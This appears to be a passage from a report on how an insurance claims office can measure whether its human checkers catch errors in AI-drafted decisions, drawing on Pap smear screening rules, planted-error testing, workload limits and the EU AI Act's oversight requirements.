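Renshaw and his colleagues describe a better method, which laboratories in Canada and Britain use. Before the full reading, a colleague looks at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds, and neither person knows the other's answer. The laboratory can then use the abnormal slides that the full reader catches to work out how many the quick reader misses, and correct for those. At a Montreal laboratory that did this with 51,792 smears, the full readers caught 85% to 88% of the abnormal ones, and individuals ranged from 64% to 100%.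 The correction assumes that the two readers' misses are unrelated, so even these figures are too high if the same slides are hard for both.

Most people pass the yearly test. CMS's *National Cytology Proficiency Test Results* show that 9% of people failed their first test in 2005 and 3% in 2012. In 2025, 97% of 8,535 people passed, according to CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*. But CAP Today's *Pap proficiency testing*, from 2014, found no solid peer-reviewed evidence that the test improves patient care, and Moriarty told Paxton that people had mainly got better at taking it. The law calls for announced and unannounced tests under normal working conditions where practicable, but laboratories usually get at least 30 days' notice.

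Ten slides are also too few to judge a screener reliably. If each slide counted as either right or wrong, a screener who is right 80% of the time would pass on the first attempt 38% of the time, and within two attempts 61% of the time. OncoTherapy Network's *Improvements in Pap screenings proposed* describes a 2009 proposal to require 20 slides every two years, but the regulation still requires ten a year.

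The test may have helped by discouraging the weakest readers. Pathologists who read smears without a screener's help failed most often, at 33% in 2005. The number of them taking the test fell from 468 that year to 183 in 2025, while the total number of people tested fell by only a third.

Moriarty credits the workload limits with more of the improvement since 1988, although she says officials chose the numbers "without any scientific backing". Her view is an expert's opinion, but it fits studies that found screeners catch less as they read more. Proposed revisions to state standards from New York's state laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), include a limit of 80 smears a day. Limits need enforcement, though. Robert Bredt, who inspects laboratories, told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory discover for itself that somebody had read too many slides. He also estimated that 95% to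 99% of screeners had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum, which suggests that few supervisors adjust it.

### A month in the claims office

The claims office can copy the combination and fix its main fault by planting errors among the drafts. The table combines the work described so far. It allows an average of seven and a half minutes per draft, because checkers record their own judgement first on half the drafts. It also adds eight altered but correct drafts a month, to test whether checkers can recognise a planted draft.

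| Work | Amount each month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 200 drafts | 25 |
| Refusals and targeted checks | 590 drafts | 74 |
| Reading planted drafts | 22 wrong, 8 correct | 4 |
| Warm-up on closed claims | 20 minutes a week for each checker | 7 |
| Settling claims without AI | 4 for each checker | 13 |
| Writing and confirming planted drafts | 30 | 21 |
| Settling flags | About 10 on real drafts, 13 on planted errors | 6 |
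| Feedback meeting and records | One meeting | 10 |
| Training new checkers | One a year | 30 |
| Total | | 190 |

The programme costs about 11,700 dollars a month, at 60 dollars an hour plus bonuses. Reading all 10,000 drafts would take 833 hours and cost 50,000 dollars. The programme catches only about two and a half of the month's ten errors, nearly all of them wrong refusals, while reading everything would catch six. Each extra error caught by reading everything would take more than 180 additional hours of work. An office that finds seven or eight wrong letters a month unacceptable needs a better AI or drafts that are easier to check.

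Each of the five checkers spends about six hours a week on the programme and the rest of their time on other work, including appeals. Someone outside the team writes the planted errors, and a second expert confirms them. A senior claims handler settles the flags. One named manager must be able to hold letters, or stop using the AI for a kind of claim, without first asking whoever is responsible for output.

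The office should also set a daily limit of 24 drafts per checker, which would allow about three times the usual load. This number is as much a guess as the laboratories' 100. The software should stop giving a checker drafts once they reach the limit, so that nobody has to work out afterwards whether it was exceeded.

### What the office can claim

The next table assumes that the AI stays the same throughout and that the team catches 60% of planted errors. The ceilings on the error rate are cautious because they use the lower end of the range for the detection rate.

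| | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Planted errors | 132 | 264 | 528 |
| Likely range of the team's detection rate | 51–68% | 54–66% | 56–64% |
| Error rate at most, if random checks confirm no errors | 1 in 205 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 890 |
| Error rate at most, if they confirm one | 1 in 130 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 560 |
| Chance of confirming none, if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 24% | 6% |

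The office learns much more about refusals, because it reads all of them. After a year it will have read 6,000 and confirmed about 29 errors. If checkers catch 60% of errors, about 48 refusals were wrong, or 1 in 125, and the 19 or so that checkers missed went out to customers. The office should publish this rate alongside its overall figure, because saying only that at most 1 in 430 decisions are wrong would be true but would hide the higher error rate among refusals.

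Even after two years, the office can't quite claim an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000. It also can't rank its checkers, because each will have seen about 106 planted errors, half the number the airport researchers recommend before a score has consequences for anyone. The measured detection rate covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, and it comes from a queue in which about one draft in 37 contains a planted error. If the AI changes, the count of random checks starts again, but the detection rate carries over unless the new version makes new kinds of mistake.

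### What to do when something goes wrong

The office should write its responses down before it needs them, because a manager with a backlog will find reasons to wait another month.

| What happens | At once | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The team catches 8 or fewer of 22 planted errors in a month, or 31 or fewer of 66 in three months | Add a second reader, from outside the team if possible, for refusals and very large payments | Give everyone an open test, and re-read refusals approved since the last good result |
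| One checker catches 9 or fewer of about 26 in six months | Give that checker an open test | If they fail, retrain them and re-read what they approved |
| Somebody confirms a real error | Correct it and contact the customer if the letter has gone out | Search for other decisions with the same cause |
| The supplier updates the AI | Try the new version on closed claims first | Read its first 500 drafts and restart the count |
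| Checkers raise three or fewer flags on real drafts in a month | Make sure the system still records flags | Compare with the results on planted drafts |

The three-month rule is meant to detect slow declines. If the team still catches 60% of errors, the rule will give a false alarm in about one three-month period in 50. If the rate has slipped to 45%, the rule will detect the drop about two times in three. Before blaming the checkers, the office should see whether that period's planted errors were unusually hard. If detection really has fallen, the office also has to raise its upper bound on the AI's error rate.

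For a single checker, nine catches out of 26 is only a reason to look closer. Someone who usually catches 60% of errors would catch nine or fewer less than 1% of the time, and someone who usually catches 30% would do so about three-quarters of the time. The office then decides using the open test, which has 50 wrong drafts and 50 correct ones. It could set the pass mark at catching 23 of the wrong drafts, and a checker who usually catches 60% would fail less than 2% of the time. The checker keeps their hourly pay whatever the result. If they fail, another checker who has passed reads everything they approve until they pass a new test.

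The office should also evaluate all the drafts this person has approved since they last passed a test. Laboratories already have to do this for equipment. When a routine control test fails, they must evaluate all patient results since the last acceptable run. The smear rules oddly require less when a screener fails for the second time, since the laboratory has to re-examine only the slides they read after the notice of failure.

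Suppose a checker catches only 20% of errors, and their last good result was six months ago. Since then they have read about 600 refusals, of which about five were wrong, and they passed four of those five. Re-reading all 600 takes 50 hours and should find two or three of the four, or roughly 22 hours per error found. That is well worth it, since the customers can still get their money. For small payments, re-reading a random sample is enough to show whether the office should re-read the rest.

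Whoever does this re-reading shouldn't know whose work it is. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes a Polish audit of smears that had looked normal in women who later had cervical cancer. The audit identified 613 such slides and picked another 1,226 at random to mix with them, so that the three experts couldn't tell which were suspect. The office can mix in refusals that other checkers approved. It should also plant some errors, or it will repeat the laboratories' mistake of trusting an untested second reading.

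AI errors often share a cause, so when the office confirms an error, it should search past letters that relied on the same clause, much as a laboratory rechecks a patient's old smears. If it confirms a second error of the same kind within three months, it should read every draft of that kind until it has a long enough run without errors.

Laboratories must test known samples before they resume work after a complete change of reagents, the chemicals a test uses. A new AI version calls for the same precaution, so the contract should require the supplier to announce updates. The office first compares the two versions on 200 closed claims, then reads the new version's first 500 live drafts, which takes 42 hours. The usual checks use about a third of the team's daily limit of 120 drafts, so reading the 500 drafts takes a little over six working days. The old version should handle the other claims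 during that time.

The team normally raises about ten flags a month on real drafts, and about eight of them are false alarms. A better AI can't explain a month with hardly any flags, because the false alarms would continue even if the AI were perfect. If the checkers are also catching fewer planted errors, they have probably stopped reading closely. If they are still catching as many, they may have become better at telling right from wrong, or they may have learned to recognise planted drafts. The altered but correct drafts can help to show which.

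### What an outside judge should ask for

A regulator, auditor or large customer who wants to know whether an organisation's checking is real should ask for records. The middle column shows the records the claims office could produce after a year.

| Ask for | The claims office's answer | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught, with its range and by kind of error | 158 of 264, or 54–66% | "Our reviewers found no problems" |
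| False alarms | About 95 in 9,500 real drafts | Almost none, or no record |
| Time per check | The spread of times, as well as an average of five to ten minutes | Many approvals in under a minute |
| Who sets the planted errors | Someone outside the team, with a second expert | A manager whose pay depends on the score |
| What happened after failures | Dated alarms, with what the office re-read and found | No failures, or failures with no re-reading |
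| How the office picks random checks | A draw from the claims register, after the AI has finished the draft | "We review 2% of decisions" |

Whoever judges the programme should read a dozen of the planted errors, since an organisation can reach any detection rate by making them easy enough. In smear screening, outside bodies set the test. CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* names two approved organisations, and at least three specialist doctors must agree unanimously on every slide. This makes the test fair, but Moriarty complains that the test uses the clearest slides and so doesn't identify people who struggle with everyday ones. Laboratories must treat samples in the general testing programme exactly as they treat patients' samples. A laboratory that deliberately sends them elsewhere for analysis can lose its certificate for at least a year.

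A judge can also plant some errors in the work, with the organisation's help in blocking their release. As few as five can expose a team that approves everything without checking. Such a team will miss all five, while a team that catches 60% of errors would do so only about 1% of the time. This quick test can't distinguish a good team from a mediocre one, and it works only if the checkers don't know that the judge is there.

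Gaube and colleagues offer a template that auditors and regulators can use to document who oversees an AI system, what information those people receive and what they have the authority to do. When the researchers applied it to hiring, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. Anyone judging a programme should ask for such a document first, because a high detection rate is of little use if checkers can't stop a letter from going out. They also need test results, because a completed template only describes how the checking should work.

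### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

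Article 14 sets no detection rate, sample size or workload limit, and it doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. Awareness is also a weak remedy. Fleck and Mitroff warned participants that targets would be rare, and the participants still missed many.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias and divides responsibility unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. In the claims office, the supplier could put a warning on every draft. But the office decides how many drafts people read, how long they have and whether they lose money by flagging one, and these decisions probably matter more than the warning.

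The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, as 2 August 2028. The high-risk duties may never apply to the claims office, because the Act's high-risk entry for insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A separate duty to support staff's understanding of AI already applies to every organisation that uses it.

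No AI law or published AI standard seems to require an organisation to measure what share of errors its checkers catch. The closest rules come from older fields. US law requires smear screeners to pass a test on known slides, and European airports must retrain security screeners who miss too many projected weapons. The European standards that will explain how to comply with the AI Act could include such a requirement. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) said in July that these standards had not yet been published, and that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish them.
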